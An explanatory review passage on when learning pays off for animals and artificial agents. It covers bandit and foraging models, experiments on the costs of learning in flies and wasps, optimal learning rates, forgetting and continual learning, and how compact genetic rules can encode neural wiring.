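Lange and Sprekeler then tested whether meta-learning arrives at the same solutions. They used recurrent networks, which can keep track of past rewards without changing their weights because the activity at one step feeds into the next. At each pull, the network received its previous action, its previous reward and a signal of the elapsed time, but no information about σp or σl. The outer loop trained it over 30,000 lifetimes, each with a new bandit.

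Exploration was measured by how often the trained networks pulled the uncertain arm in test bandits where that arm was always the worse one. As the theory predicts, networks from conditions where learning is worthwhile tried the uncertain arm for a while and then settled on the better one. Networks from the other conditions always chose the safe arm, even in lifetimes when it was the wrong choice. The boundary between the two groups moved with the length of the lifetime, also as predicted.

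Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. When 1,000 networks were trained from different starting points, with a lifetime of 100 pulls and learning only just the better strategy, some never touched the uncertain arm, while the others explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. Near the boundary, never exploring and exploring properly earn almost the same reward, but exploring a little earns less than either. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can get stuck at either of the two good strategies. A network's failure to learn therefore does not show that learning was the worse strategy. Averaging over many networks can also be misleading, because the average may describe a strategy that few of them use.

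A second experiment used a maze on a six-by-six grid, with three goals that the agents couldn't see. The smallest reward was in the same place in every lifetime. The medium reward could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, but neither moved during a lifetime. An agent that reached a goal collected the reward and went back to the start, so it could return to the same goal many times.

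Agents trained with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lifetimes searched for the largest. Once they had found it, they took a shorter route on later trips. When they no longer had time to reach it again, they switched to the small reward, which was easier to reach. Lifetime therefore affected both whether the agents explored and what they searched for.

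These strategies transferred poorly to other lifetimes. When agents had more or less time than in training, their reward per step fell as the mismatch grew. Agents trained for short lives kept collecting the small reward even when they had plenty of time to find a bigger one. In robotics, engineers have reason to train a robot with a short lifetime so that it adapts quickly, before it damages itself. But this also biases the robot towards exploring too little to find the best solution.

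### When natural selection sets the learning period

*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, by Magdalena Kozielska and Franz Weissing, applies simulated natural selection to a similar trade-off. Each of 1,000 simulated animals has a network of ten nodes (one input, two layers of four nodes each, and one output) that predicts how nutritious a food is from a cue such as its colour. The possible cues form a circle, with the best food at one point and worse food further away. The best point sometimes moves, but only between generations.

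An animal spends the first part of its life learning. At each step it meets a random food, predicts its quality, and finds out the true quality. It then adjusts the four connections that lead to the output node:

Δw = L × (Q − Qp) × x.

Here Δw is the change in a connection's strength, Q is the true quality, Qp is the predicted quality, x is the activity of the node that the connection comes from, and L is the learning rate. The strength stays the same if the prediction is correct or that node is inactive. All the other connections are fixed from birth.

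After the learning period, the animal forages. At each step it chooses from five foods, and the more energy it collects in total, the more offspring it can expect to have. The offspring inherit its original network, its learning rate and the length of its learning period, with occasional mutations. They don't inherit anything it learned. The only disadvantage of learning is that it leaves less time for foraging.

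An animal that chose food at random would get about 41% of the energy it would get by always choosing the best food on offer. When the best point moved a long way every generation, animals without learning did no better than chance, and learning evolved. When it moved only a little every 100 generations, inherited predictions kept up so well that non-learners chose food about as well as learners. Time spent learning was then wasted, and the learning period shrank towards zero.

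Kozielska and Weissing compared lifespans of 500 and 50 steps. When the animals lived for 500 steps and the environment changed every generation, they evolved to spend about 17 steps learning. More practice would have improved their choices slightly, but not enough to make up for the lost foraging. With a lifespan of 50, each step of learning took 2% of an animal's life instead of 0.2%. Learning evolved less often, particularly where inheritance could partly keep up with the changes. When it did evolve, the animals spent fewer steps but a larger share of their lives on it, and they chose food less well than the long-lived animals.

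When the task was harder because only a narrow range of cues indicated good food, learning evolved less easily than in the standard conditions, even though mistakes did more harm and learning should therefore have been more valuable. This was probably because most of the foods an animal sampled were almost worthless, so it learned little from them about where the good food was. The result resembles the third case of the bandit, where knowledge is valuable but an agent gains it too slowly from experience.

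Whenever learning evolved under the standard conditions, the learning rate ended up close to 0.5, regardless of how often or how far the best point moved. In earlier models, environmental change did affect how animals should learn. Kozielska and Weissing suggest that the results differ because learning in most of those models adjusts a single quantity, while the animals in their own model adjust four connections and can find the best food wherever it is. Once the animals could learn well, their innate predictions stopped following the environment and stayed roughly the same over the generations, so each newborn had the same problem to solve however recently the best point had moved.

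The result must also depend on the environment staying the same during each animal's life. What an animal learned never went out of date, so it had no need to replace old knowledge. We can therefore infer little from the result about the best learning rate when the environment keeps changing within a lifetime.

Models also disagree about the effect of lifespan. Kozielska and Weissing found only two earlier models that examined it. In a foraging model by Eliassen and colleagues, animals with shorter life expectancies should invest less in learning. In a simpler model by Liedtke and Fromhage, investment in learning speed should be highest for short and intermediate lifespans. The break-even example shows how both can be right, because a short life makes spending time on learning less valuable but learning quickly more valuable.

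### What learning costs besides time

Mery divides the costs of learning into three kinds. The first is the cost of being naive, which includes the early mistakes and lost time in all the models above. Bumblebees, for example, need practice to handle a new type of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are not yet good at finding food. The second is the cost of using the ability to learn, such as the energy needed to store a memory. The third is the cost of having the ability even if the animal never learns anything, such as having to build and maintain extra nerve tissue.

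Indirect evidence suggests that the costs of learning are substantial. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, reason that learning is probably costly because selective breeding can make rats and flies learn better, yet natural selection has not done so. But the costs still have to be measured directly, because better learners can be outcompeted even when learning has no cost. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, found that simple trial-and-error learners can outcompete animals that also work out what their untried actions would have earned, particularly when the same two partners cooperate repeatedly.

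Mery tested whether the ability to learn put flies at a disadvantage, using the populations that had evolved to remember which fruit was bitter. He put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a small vial with ten from a standard laboratory strain, whose white eyes made the survivors easy to tell apart. With plenty of yeast, larvae from the selected and control populations survived equally well. When he cut the yeast to two-fifths or one-fifth of that amount, the selected larvae competed less well than the controls. The larvae had no learning task, so the ability itself seemed to put them at a disadvantage. Inbreeding did not explain the difference, since crosses between different selected populations did no better.

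Using the ability to learn reduced egg laying in adult flies. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) trained flies every day for 24 days, adding quinine to pineapple one day and to orange the next. They compared each group with flies from the same population that never encountered quinine, and kept all of them short of food. After about 12 days, the trained flies from the selected populations began to lay fewer eggs than their untrained relatives. Training had no such effect on the control flies, which showed no detectable learning, so quinine alone does not explain the decline.

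Egg-laying fell clearly in two of the five selected populations. In the last six days, the populations that still learned well were the ones whose egg-laying had fallen most, with a correlation of −0.93, although a correlation across only five populations is weak evidence. Mery and Kawecki suggest that the flies may have put energy into memories instead of eggs. Alternatively, flies with good memories may have come to associate both fruits with bitterness and held back their eggs. The drop would then have come from a task that reversed every day, and an animal learning something more stable might not suffer it. But this explanation predicts that the flies whose egg-laying fell most should also have learned worst by the end, and the opposite happened.

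Other experiments support the idea that memory uses up scarce resources. Flies have a long-term memory that requires new proteins, and another lasting but less stable form that does not. According to Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, forming the first kind made flies more vulnerable to drying out, while forming the second had no detectable effect. Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, used the drop in survival during starvation to estimate that forming long-term memories takes about 10 millijoules per bit, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

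Plaçais and Preat found in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events, which appears to save the resources this learning would use. The flies could still form such memories, since artificially activating two pairs of neurons during training restored them. An animal can therefore learn less when resources are short.

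Learning ability may also shorten life. Burger and colleagues found that flies selected for better learning had lives 15% shorter on average than unselected flies. They also found that flies selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared under both kinds of selection, the shorter lives are much less likely to have been an accident of one experiment.

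If learning shortens life, the break-even point can rise sharply. In the opening example, if a shorter life meant 15% fewer trials, an animal with an 80% innate response would need a normal lifetime of more than 60n trials for learning to be worthwhile, instead of 3n. The effect on a real fly would be smaller, because flies lay fewer eggs as they age, so losing the end of life reduces their offspring by less than 15%.

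Similar measurements in a wasp showed much smaller drawbacks to better learning. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) studied *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They had bred wasps for ten generations from females that quickly learned which colour indicated a pupa. On a scale from 0 (no learned preference) to 100 (a perfect one), the wasps' score had risen from 23 to 34. The selected wasps were similar to the controls in fat, size, and number of eggs and offspring. They had better memory after one day, and this did not weaken their memory over the following four days.

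The only sign of a cost appeared in populations where selection had stopped. Twenty-two generations later, their wasps still scored 17 points higher than the controls, while wasps from populations that the researchers had kept selecting every six or seven generations scored 25 points higher. Liefting and colleagues interpret the gap as a slow return to ordinary learning, and therefore as evidence of a small cost. But occasional selection might instead have improved the second group further, without any loss in the first.

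The wasp results do not rule out costs like those in flies. The estimated risk of death at any given age was 22% higher in the selected wasps, but the uncertainty ranged from 12% lower to 69% higher, so the cost to lifespan could be substantial. The wasps in that test also always had honey and water. In flies, the cost to larvae disappeared when food was plentiful, and the fall in egg-laying appeared when food was short. The selected wasps might show similar costs if they had to compete for food or go without it.

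Liefting and colleagues suspect that the main drawbacks of fast learning are instead the time it takes, the mistakes made along the way, and the risk of quickly learning something that turns out to be unreliable. The bandit and foraging models include the first two drawbacks, which alone are enough to make learning a bad choice for many short-lived agents.

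## How fast an agent should revise what it knows when the world keeps changing

Unlike Kozielska and Weissing's simulated foragers, most animals can't rely on what they learn staying true for life. A bee may learn in the morning that a patch of clover is full of nectar, then find an empty flower there in the afternoon. It has to judge whether the patch has run dry or that one flower just happened to be empty.

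The learning rate is the weight an agent gives each new observation. A low rate makes the agent slow to adjust when the world changes, and a high rate makes it overreact to noise. For a simple kind of change, we can calculate exactly which rate best balances these two errors.

### The best learning rate for a drifting world

Suppose the nectar in a meadow drifts at random, so that at each step the true amount, x, changes by a random quantity with mean zero and variance q. The bee can't measure x directly. Each visit gives it an observation, y, which is x plus a random error with variance s. The bee keeps a single estimate, m, and revises it after each visit:

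new m = old m + K × (y − old m).

K is the learning rate. At K = 0 the bee ignores what it observes, and at K = 1 it believes the latest observation completely.

Let P be the variance of the bee's error just after a revision. The meadow then drifts, which raises the variance to P + q. The bee now has an old estimate with error variance P + q and a new observation with error variance s. If the errors follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the observation gets a weight of

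K = (P + q) / (P + q + s).

Combining the two leaves an error variance of K × s. After enough visits, each revision removes as much error as the drift adds, so P settles at K × s. Putting that in place of P and rearranging gives

K² / (1 − K) = q / s.

If r = q/s, the solution is K = (√(r² + 4r) − r) / 2. This is the steady-state gain of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity.

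If s = 1 and the meadow drifts slowly, with q = 0.01, the best learning rate is about 0.095. An observation from ten visits ago has 37% of the weight of the latest one, so the bee has a memory of about ten observations. If the meadow drifts faster, with q = 1 and still with s = 1, the best rate is about 0.62. The latest observation makes up 62% of the estimate, the one before it 24%, and the one before that 9%.

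When drift is slow, K is small and 1 − K is close to 1, so the best learning rate is close to √(q/s). For q = 0.01 and s = 1, this approximation gives 0.1, near the exact answer. Because of the square root, the best rate for a meadow with a quarter of the drift variance is about half as high.

We can also work out how much a badly chosen rate costs. For any fixed K, the average squared error after a revision is ((1 − K)² × q + K² × s) / (K × (2 − K)). The part with q in it comes from lag and the part with s from noise:

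| Learning rate | Slow drift: error from lag | Slow drift: error from noise | Slow drift: total error | Fast drift: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 49.3 |
| 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.62 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the fast meadow, a bee with the right learning rate for the slow meadow has more than four times the error of a bee that believes every observation.

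An inherited estimate helps a bee only early in life. At a learning rate of 0.095, the estimate it was born with makes up 37% of its current estimate after ten observations, and less than 1% after fifty. An inherited learning rate helps throughout life, provided that drift and noise stay similar from one generation to the next. If the meadow never drifts, the best rate falls towards zero as observations accumulate. A bee that starts out knowing nothing should then give its nth observation a weight of 1/n, which amounts to averaging everything it has seen.

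### Memory and the pace of change

Many environments switch between states instead of drifting. *Constructing stability* (Lee, Flack and Krakauer, 2024) models this case with a resource that is more often on one side than the other, for example on the left about 60% of the time. At each step the favoured side has a small chance, 1/τE, of flipping, so τE is the typical time between flips. The agent revises its estimate of the bias with the same kind of rule as the bee. Its memory, τm, is the time over which the weight of an old observation falls to 37% of its initial value. The agent's score depends on how far its probabilities are from the true ones.

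After a flip, the agent has the wrong estimate for about τm steps. Lee and colleagues take the cost of each of those steps to be proportional to τm as well, so the average cost of being out of date is C × τm²/τE, where C is a constant. Between flips, a longer memory averages over more observations, which brings a benefit of roughly G × log τm, where G is another constant. Making the memory one step longer therefore adds about 2C × τm/τE to the cost and G/τm to the benefit. The two are equal when

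τm = √(G × τE / 2C),

so the best memory grows as the square root of the time between flips. Complexity Science Hub's *Why Elephants Never Forget* (2024) gives the example of an environment that fluctuates half as fast, where the learning rate should fall by a factor of only 1.4. The agent's remaining error also shrinks, in proportion to 1/√τE.

This rough argument keeps only the largest terms, but Lee and colleagues found that their numerical results approached the same square root when flips were rare. The bee's formula also gives this square root, because a jump of fixed size with probability 1/τE adds variance proportional to 1/τE at each step, and the best learning rate for slow drift is proportional to the square root of that variance.

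Lee and colleagues then let agents change how often the environment flips. "Stabilisers" make flips rarer when their estimate is close to the truth, and "destabilisers" make them more common. At one strength in the model, a stabiliser with a perfect estimate prevents 95% of flips. The time between flips is then 20 times as long, and by the square-root rule the stabiliser's best memory is about 4.5 times as long.

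Agents that stabilise their environment can still lose out in evolution, because other agents can benefit from the stability without contributing to it. When passive agents enter a population of stabilisers, flips become slightly more common and the best memory becomes slightly shorter. Passive agents with that shorter memory outcompete the stabilisers, which makes flips more common still, until no stabilisers are left. But stabilisers can also invade a passive population, so a shared environment has no generally stable outcome. Stabilisers win permanently only if they can keep the benefit to themselves, as an animal does when it hides food that only it can find. Destabilisers can succeed only by making the environment worse for everyone.

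The model's prediction about body size is weaker. It assumes that an animal's lifetime is proportional to τE, the timescale of environmental change, so large and small animals live through a similar number of changes. Under this assumption, larger animals have slower environments and make smaller errors, but their bodies use more energy. Lee and colleagues conclude that learning costs matter most for small, short-lived animals. The assumption is doubtful because a mouse and an elephant on the same savanna experience the same dry season. The "learning cost" here is also the cost of having an inaccurate estimate, so evidence that flies use energy to form memories does not test the prediction.

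### When faster change favours slower learning

In the drifting meadow, the best learning rate always increases with drift. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) found a different pattern when they evolved the learning rate in simulation.

The simplest simulated agents stay in one place and predict the value of each food they receive. A food is a mixture of ingredients, some nutritious and some poisonous, and the ingredients' values switch at random between two sets. An agent inherits connection strengths halfway between the two sets and a rule for changing them. After each prediction, it finds out the food's value, with some noise, and applies the rule. In every generation, the best 10% of agents survive and mutated copies of them replace the rest.

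The agents evolved essentially the same error-correcting rule that Kozielska and Weissing built into their animals. The agents' learning rate was higher when the two sets of values were further apart and lower when the feedback was noisier. When the sets were similar and the feedback was very noisy, the rate fell to about zero, so the agents kept their inherited values, halfway between the two sets, for life.

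In Giannakakis and colleagues' environment, which moves between two states, the evolved learning rate rose quickly as switches became more common, peaked, and then slowly declined to zero. An agent that stays halfway between the two states has a limited error however fast the switches come, and once they come too fast to follow, learning only adds noise to that error. The learning rate has no such peak in the meadow because the nectar can drift any distance from where it started, so a bee that stops learning makes ever larger errors.

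The foraging agents had a harder task. Each one moved around a plane for 5,000 steps, and its score was the total value of the food it ate. A small network learned to judge food during the agent's life and passed its output to a larger network that controlled movement. The larger network evolved over the generations but didn't change during life. Again, the learning rate was higher when the environments differed more and fell as switches became more common, but without the initial rise seen in the stationary agents. Giannakakis and colleagues suggest that the foragers may have met too little food or lived too short a time for the rise to appear, and say that firm conclusions would need more data.

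The connection between the two networks mattered as much as the environment. Stationary agents needed accurate predictions, so they repeatedly evolved the same learning rule. The foragers evolved many different rules that worked about equally well. Some learned the values backwards, so that good food produced a negative signal, but their movement networks had evolved to approach food that produced a negative signal. When the researchers restricted the signal to two values, the rules became more alike and the learned connections varied less. A simulated animal can depend heavily on learning without learning an accurate picture of its world, if the inherited part of its network responds appropriately to what it learns.

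### Forgetting that helps and forgetting that harms

A bee with a constant learning rate forgets automatically, because each revision reduces the weight of everything before it. Learners that simply add up their experience have much more trouble when the world changes. Makmal, Melnikov and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this in *Meta-learning within Projective Simulation* with a game in which an attacker shows a symbol and then moves left or right. The agent must learn which way to move to block the attacker, but the attacker occasionally reverses what the symbols mean.

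For each symbol, the agent chooses between two moves in proportion to their strengths, which both start at 1. Suppose each success adds 1 to a move's strength and the attacker reverses its code whenever the agent reaches 80% success. To reach 80%, the right move must become four times as strong as the other, which at first takes three rewards. After the reversal, the other move has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes 15 rewards. Relearning after the next two reversals takes 60 and 240 rewards. In the simulations, relearning times also grew exponentially with the number of reversals. When the attacker instead reversed every 500 steps, agents learned only one of the two codes, and over both phases they did no better than chance.

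Makmal and colleagues prevent this build-up by letting all strengths decay towards 1 at every step. Faster decay helps the agent relearn sooner but lowers the success rate it can eventually reach, because the right move never becomes much stronger than the wrong one. No single decay rate suits both stable and changing environments, so Makmal and colleagues propose that an agent adjust its own rate. One simple policy is to forget more when performance drops and stop forgetting when performance is steady.

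Neural networks can forget too much, because the same parameters serve many purposes. For example, a tiny network might multiply each of its two inputs by a weight and add the results. It has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 0), using weights of 1 and 0. Gradient descent then trains it to answer 0 to the input (1, 1). Both inputs are equally active, so both weights fall by the same amount, to 0.5 and −0.5. The network now answers the new input correctly, but its answer to the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 1 and −1 would have given both answers correctly, but the new training did not favour them because it included no examples of the old task.

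Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, called replay, is to store old examples and mix them into later training. Replay would solve the problem in the tiny network, but it is less useful when old and new tasks conflict. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that trains on all the tasks so far with one that resets its parameters at each new task. Both agents used the same amount of computation per step.

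Old knowledge can give the replaying agent a head start, but if the tasks conflict, continuing to train on old data also leaves it with a permanent bias on the new task. Suppose the head start reduces total error by 30 points and the bias adds 0.1 points per step. Replay then lowers total error on tasks shorter than 300 steps and raises it on longer ones. Lanzillota and colleagues call this threshold the critical task duration, and their experiments with image classification and reinforcement learning supported it. This is compatible with the finding that slower change favours longer memory, because in both cases knowledge from before a change is less useful once the agent has gathered plenty of evidence since. Lanzillota and colleagues also tested an agent that trained on a window of recent tasks, and under controlled drift it did better than either extreme.

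A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained standard deep networks on long series of tasks and found that they gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who worked on that method, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the same ideas, according to the introduction to a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. That is less certain, because resetting spare units helps a network learn the next task but doesn't obviously protect weights that old and new tasks share.

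The tests may also be a poor guide to how agents learn in the real world. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) criticise existing artificial environments for changing in unnatural ways and for failing to capture what a small agent faces in a much larger world.

### Small agents in a big world

Khurram Javed and Sutton based a more general argument for continual learning on that situation. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, explains in its summary of a talk by Javed that such an agent could only approximate the best policy, even with unlimited data. Sutton argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that the agent should keep adjusting this approximation to suit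 the part of the world it is in. Researchers call this tracking, as opposed to converging on one fixed solution. If the argument is right, an agent should keep learning even in a world whose rules never change.

Tracking recent answers can work better than keeping a fixed one, even in a stationary world. Suppose a world has two regions, and the right answer is always +1 in one and always −1 in the other. An agent can store only one number and can't tell the regions apart. Its best fixed answer is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 at every step. If it instead repeats the last correct answer it saw, it makes a mistake only when it crosses the border. If it crosses on 1% of steps, its average squared error is 1% of 2², or 0.04, which is 1/25 of the fixed answer's error.

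If the agent crossed the border on more than 25% of steps, though, the fixed answer would be better. An agent that could recognise the regions and store two numbers would make no errors and never need to learn again. The case for tracking therefore depends on both how small the agent is and how long it stays in one region.

Sutton, Koop and Silver showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can beat any converging algorithm on a simple stationary problem. They found the same advantage in computer Go, whose rules never change. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, attributes the benefit to "temporal coherence", the tendency of experience to stay similar over short periods. Choosing a good learning rate also matters more for an agent that tracks. Sutton and colleagues found that an algorithm that tunes the learning rate from experience made a large long-term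 difference to tracking but only a small one to a comparable learner that converged.

Go also shows the limits of the argument. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program with a much larger network, plays at a superhuman level without changing its weights during a game. It still searches ahead from the current position, which is one way to focus on the part of the world it is in, but its larger network evidently removed much of the need to keep learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality. If a learned simulator came close enough to reality, an agent trained inside it could do well in the real world without further learning.

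Sutton replies that the world will always be bigger than any agent, because it contains many other agents. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalize this mathematically by treating the agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its environment. However large the agent grows, the environment that contains it is larger. They define a goal, "interactivity", that rewards an agent for complex behaviour that it can still learn to predict from its past experience. An agent that stops learning falls short of this goal. In their tests, standard deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which leave out the usual nonlinear step between layers, did better as they grew larger.

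The proof that an agent is always smaller than its world is convincing, but it doesn't show that continual learning is always worthwhile. Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity by how much continual learning reduces an agent's prediction error compared with an agent that has stopped learning, so their goal rewards continual learning directly. A parcel-sorting robot has a different goal, and the world outside the warehouse may be irrelevant to that goal.

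An agent can sometimes track a changing environment without changing its weights. Lange and Sprekeler's recurrent networks adapted through changes in their activity alone. But strategies learned this way can transfer poorly, so an agent that meets conditions far from those it trained on may need to change its weights too.

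## How much knowledge can be built in before experience begins

The trade-offs so far assume that an agent can inherit whatever response, bias or learning rate would serve it best. An animal inherits these through its genome, which holds limited information. Dwarkesh Patel's objection that DNA is far too small to list a brain's connections can be checked with simple arithmetic, which Zador (2019) does in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*.

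### The genome and the wiring diagram

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four types and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying the neuron that a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection.

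The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*:

| | *C. elegans* | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | About 10¹¹ |
| Capacity of the genome | 2 × 10⁸ bits | 6 × 10⁹ bits |
| Bits needed to specify the wiring | About 9 × 10⁴ | About 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The worm's genome could hold its wiring diagram about 2,000 times over. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to contain rules for growing them. Even the genome of the marbled lungfish, which has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections of a human brain. Zador calls this limit on what a genome can specify the genomic bottleneck.

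Animals could still be born knowing a lot, because a short rule can specify many connections. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* gives each neuron a binary label, a simplified representation of which genes are active in it. Five-digit labels allow 32 different neurons. The rule "connect every neuron whose label starts with 101 to every neuron whose label starts with 110" joins four neurons to four others, which makes 16 connections. Twenty-digit labels allow about a million neurons, and the same rule then makes 17 billion connections. The bottleneck excludes only brains whose wiring is too irregular for a short set of rules to describe.

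### A small network that builds a large one

Simple rules are good at producing repeated patterns, such as a grid of identical circuits, but building a web requires more specialised circuits. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact set of rules could produce networks that perform particular tasks. Their "phenotype" network, or p-network, performs the task, and a much smaller "genomic" network, or g-network, generates the p-network's weights. Given the binary labels of two neurons, the g-network outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of neurons produces a complete p-network.

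In each generation, the p-network trains on its task for a while, which changes its weights. The researchers then train the g-network to reproduce those weights from the labels. The g-network is too small to memorise them, so it can only get close by capturing regularities in the wiring. Its approximations become the starting weights of the next p-network, and the cycle begins again. In the image experiments, the researchers repeated this 500 times. They then measured how well a new p-network performed before any training of its own:

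| Task | Weights and biases in the p-network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an uncompressed network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
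| BeamRider, a video game | About 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to the trained score | Twice its starting score |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | Cheetah runs, often oddly |

A network with random weights scores 10% on either image task. Shuffling the generated weights in the digit network also lowered its score to 10%, so its ability depended on which neurons each weight connected.

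In the photograph task, the inherited weights gave the p-network a head start but did not make it learn faster. From any given score, it improved at the same rate as a network that had started from random weights and reached that score by training.

The benefit for new tasks depended on what the network had inherited. A g-network evolved on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, probably because it had captured details that only matter for digits. A g-network evolved on photographs helped with house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes and the direct copy in 4.8. Transferring only the last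 two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

The cheetah experiment shows how compression can discard habits that slow later learning. Uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or to slide along on the cheetah's back, which earned about as much reward as running. The compressed networks ran normally. After the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed ones took much longer because they had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

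### What the comparison with real genomes leaves out

In the model, the g-network learns directly from weights that the p-network acquired through training. An animal's genome gets no such direct feedback from what the brain has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is biologically unrealistic, but argue that natural selection can have a similar net effect by gradually making learned behaviour innate. They also use gradient descent at both levels, which provides much more detailed feedback than natural selection does. The experiments therefore show that compact rules for working networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them.

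The compression ratios are also hard to compare with the biological one. The highest compression that left performance nearly intact was about 3,500-fold, in BeamRider, less than a hundredth of the human ratio. The method might do better with larger networks, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. But the ratios leave out the arrangement of layers, which the researchers supplied, and a real genome also has to build the rest of the body.

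The g-network also leaves out development. It produces the same wiring every time, whereas growing brains vary. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity* (2025) summarises work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that avoids this simplification. They used an evolutionary search, without gradients, to set the probabilities of connections between types of neuron, and the resulting networks could control movement without learning. Bauer, Zubler and colleagues (2014) modelled the biology in more detail in *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks*. They simulated the growth of a cortical circuit from a single cell, with a simplified set of interacting genes directing how cells divided, moved and connected.

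### Evolving the wiring rules directly

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, removed the step in which a genome copies trained weights. In their model, each neuron has a level of activity for each of G genes, and a table records how strongly each pair of genes promotes or prevents a connection. The weights between two layers are

W = Xᵢ × O × Xₒᵀ,

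where Xᵢ and Xₒ hold the gene activity of the input and output neurons, O is the G × G table, and ᵀ means that the rows and columns of Xₒ change places. After each batch of examples, gradient descent adjusts only the gene activity and the table. The model throws the weights away and generates new ones.

A one-layer network with five genes classified over 80% of handwritten digits correctly without any direct changes to its weights. But describing each neuron's gene activity separately still took half as many numbers as listing the weights. The researchers then arranged the neurons on a grid and let each gene's activity fade with distance from a centre, as chemical signals do in a growing embryo. Each gene then needed three numbers per layer, regardless of how many neurons the layer had. A two-layer network with about 620,000 weights scored over 80% with rules described by about 150 numbers,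 roughly 4,000 times fewer than its weights.

However, recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task. An encoding built from random patterns, with no biological basis, did about as well on the two-layer network. The high compression may therefore reflect how little information the task requires more than the power of genetic rules.

The same method can build in an ability to learn. Barabási and colleagues evolved rules for networks that had to distinguish five unfamiliar written characters after one example of each and two rounds of weight updates. An uncompressed network scored 89.5%. The score was 90.5% when the rules used 10 times fewer numbers than the network's weights, 89.3% with 25 times fewer, and still 83.2% with 1,000 times fewer when the grid was used.

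In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) combined generated wiring with later learning. They built memory networks from copies of one module and used a g-network to generate the connections between them. Training those connections directly requires more parameters as modules are added, but the g-network stayed nearly the same size. In networks with small modules, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better.

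### Two views of how much is innate

Compact rules in a genome can build in either a finished skill or a readiness to learn. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring rather than clever learning algorithms. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a mouse reared by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador accepts that learning matters, particularly in humans, but argues that it is so fast because of innate wiring.

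Jacob Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that the genome supplies a general learning algorithm, a system of rewards, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and that everything else in the mind is learned. His best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers rerouted ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex and let the ferrets see, though not as well as usual. Cannell also cites blind people who navigate by echoes, which they process partly in their visual cortex.

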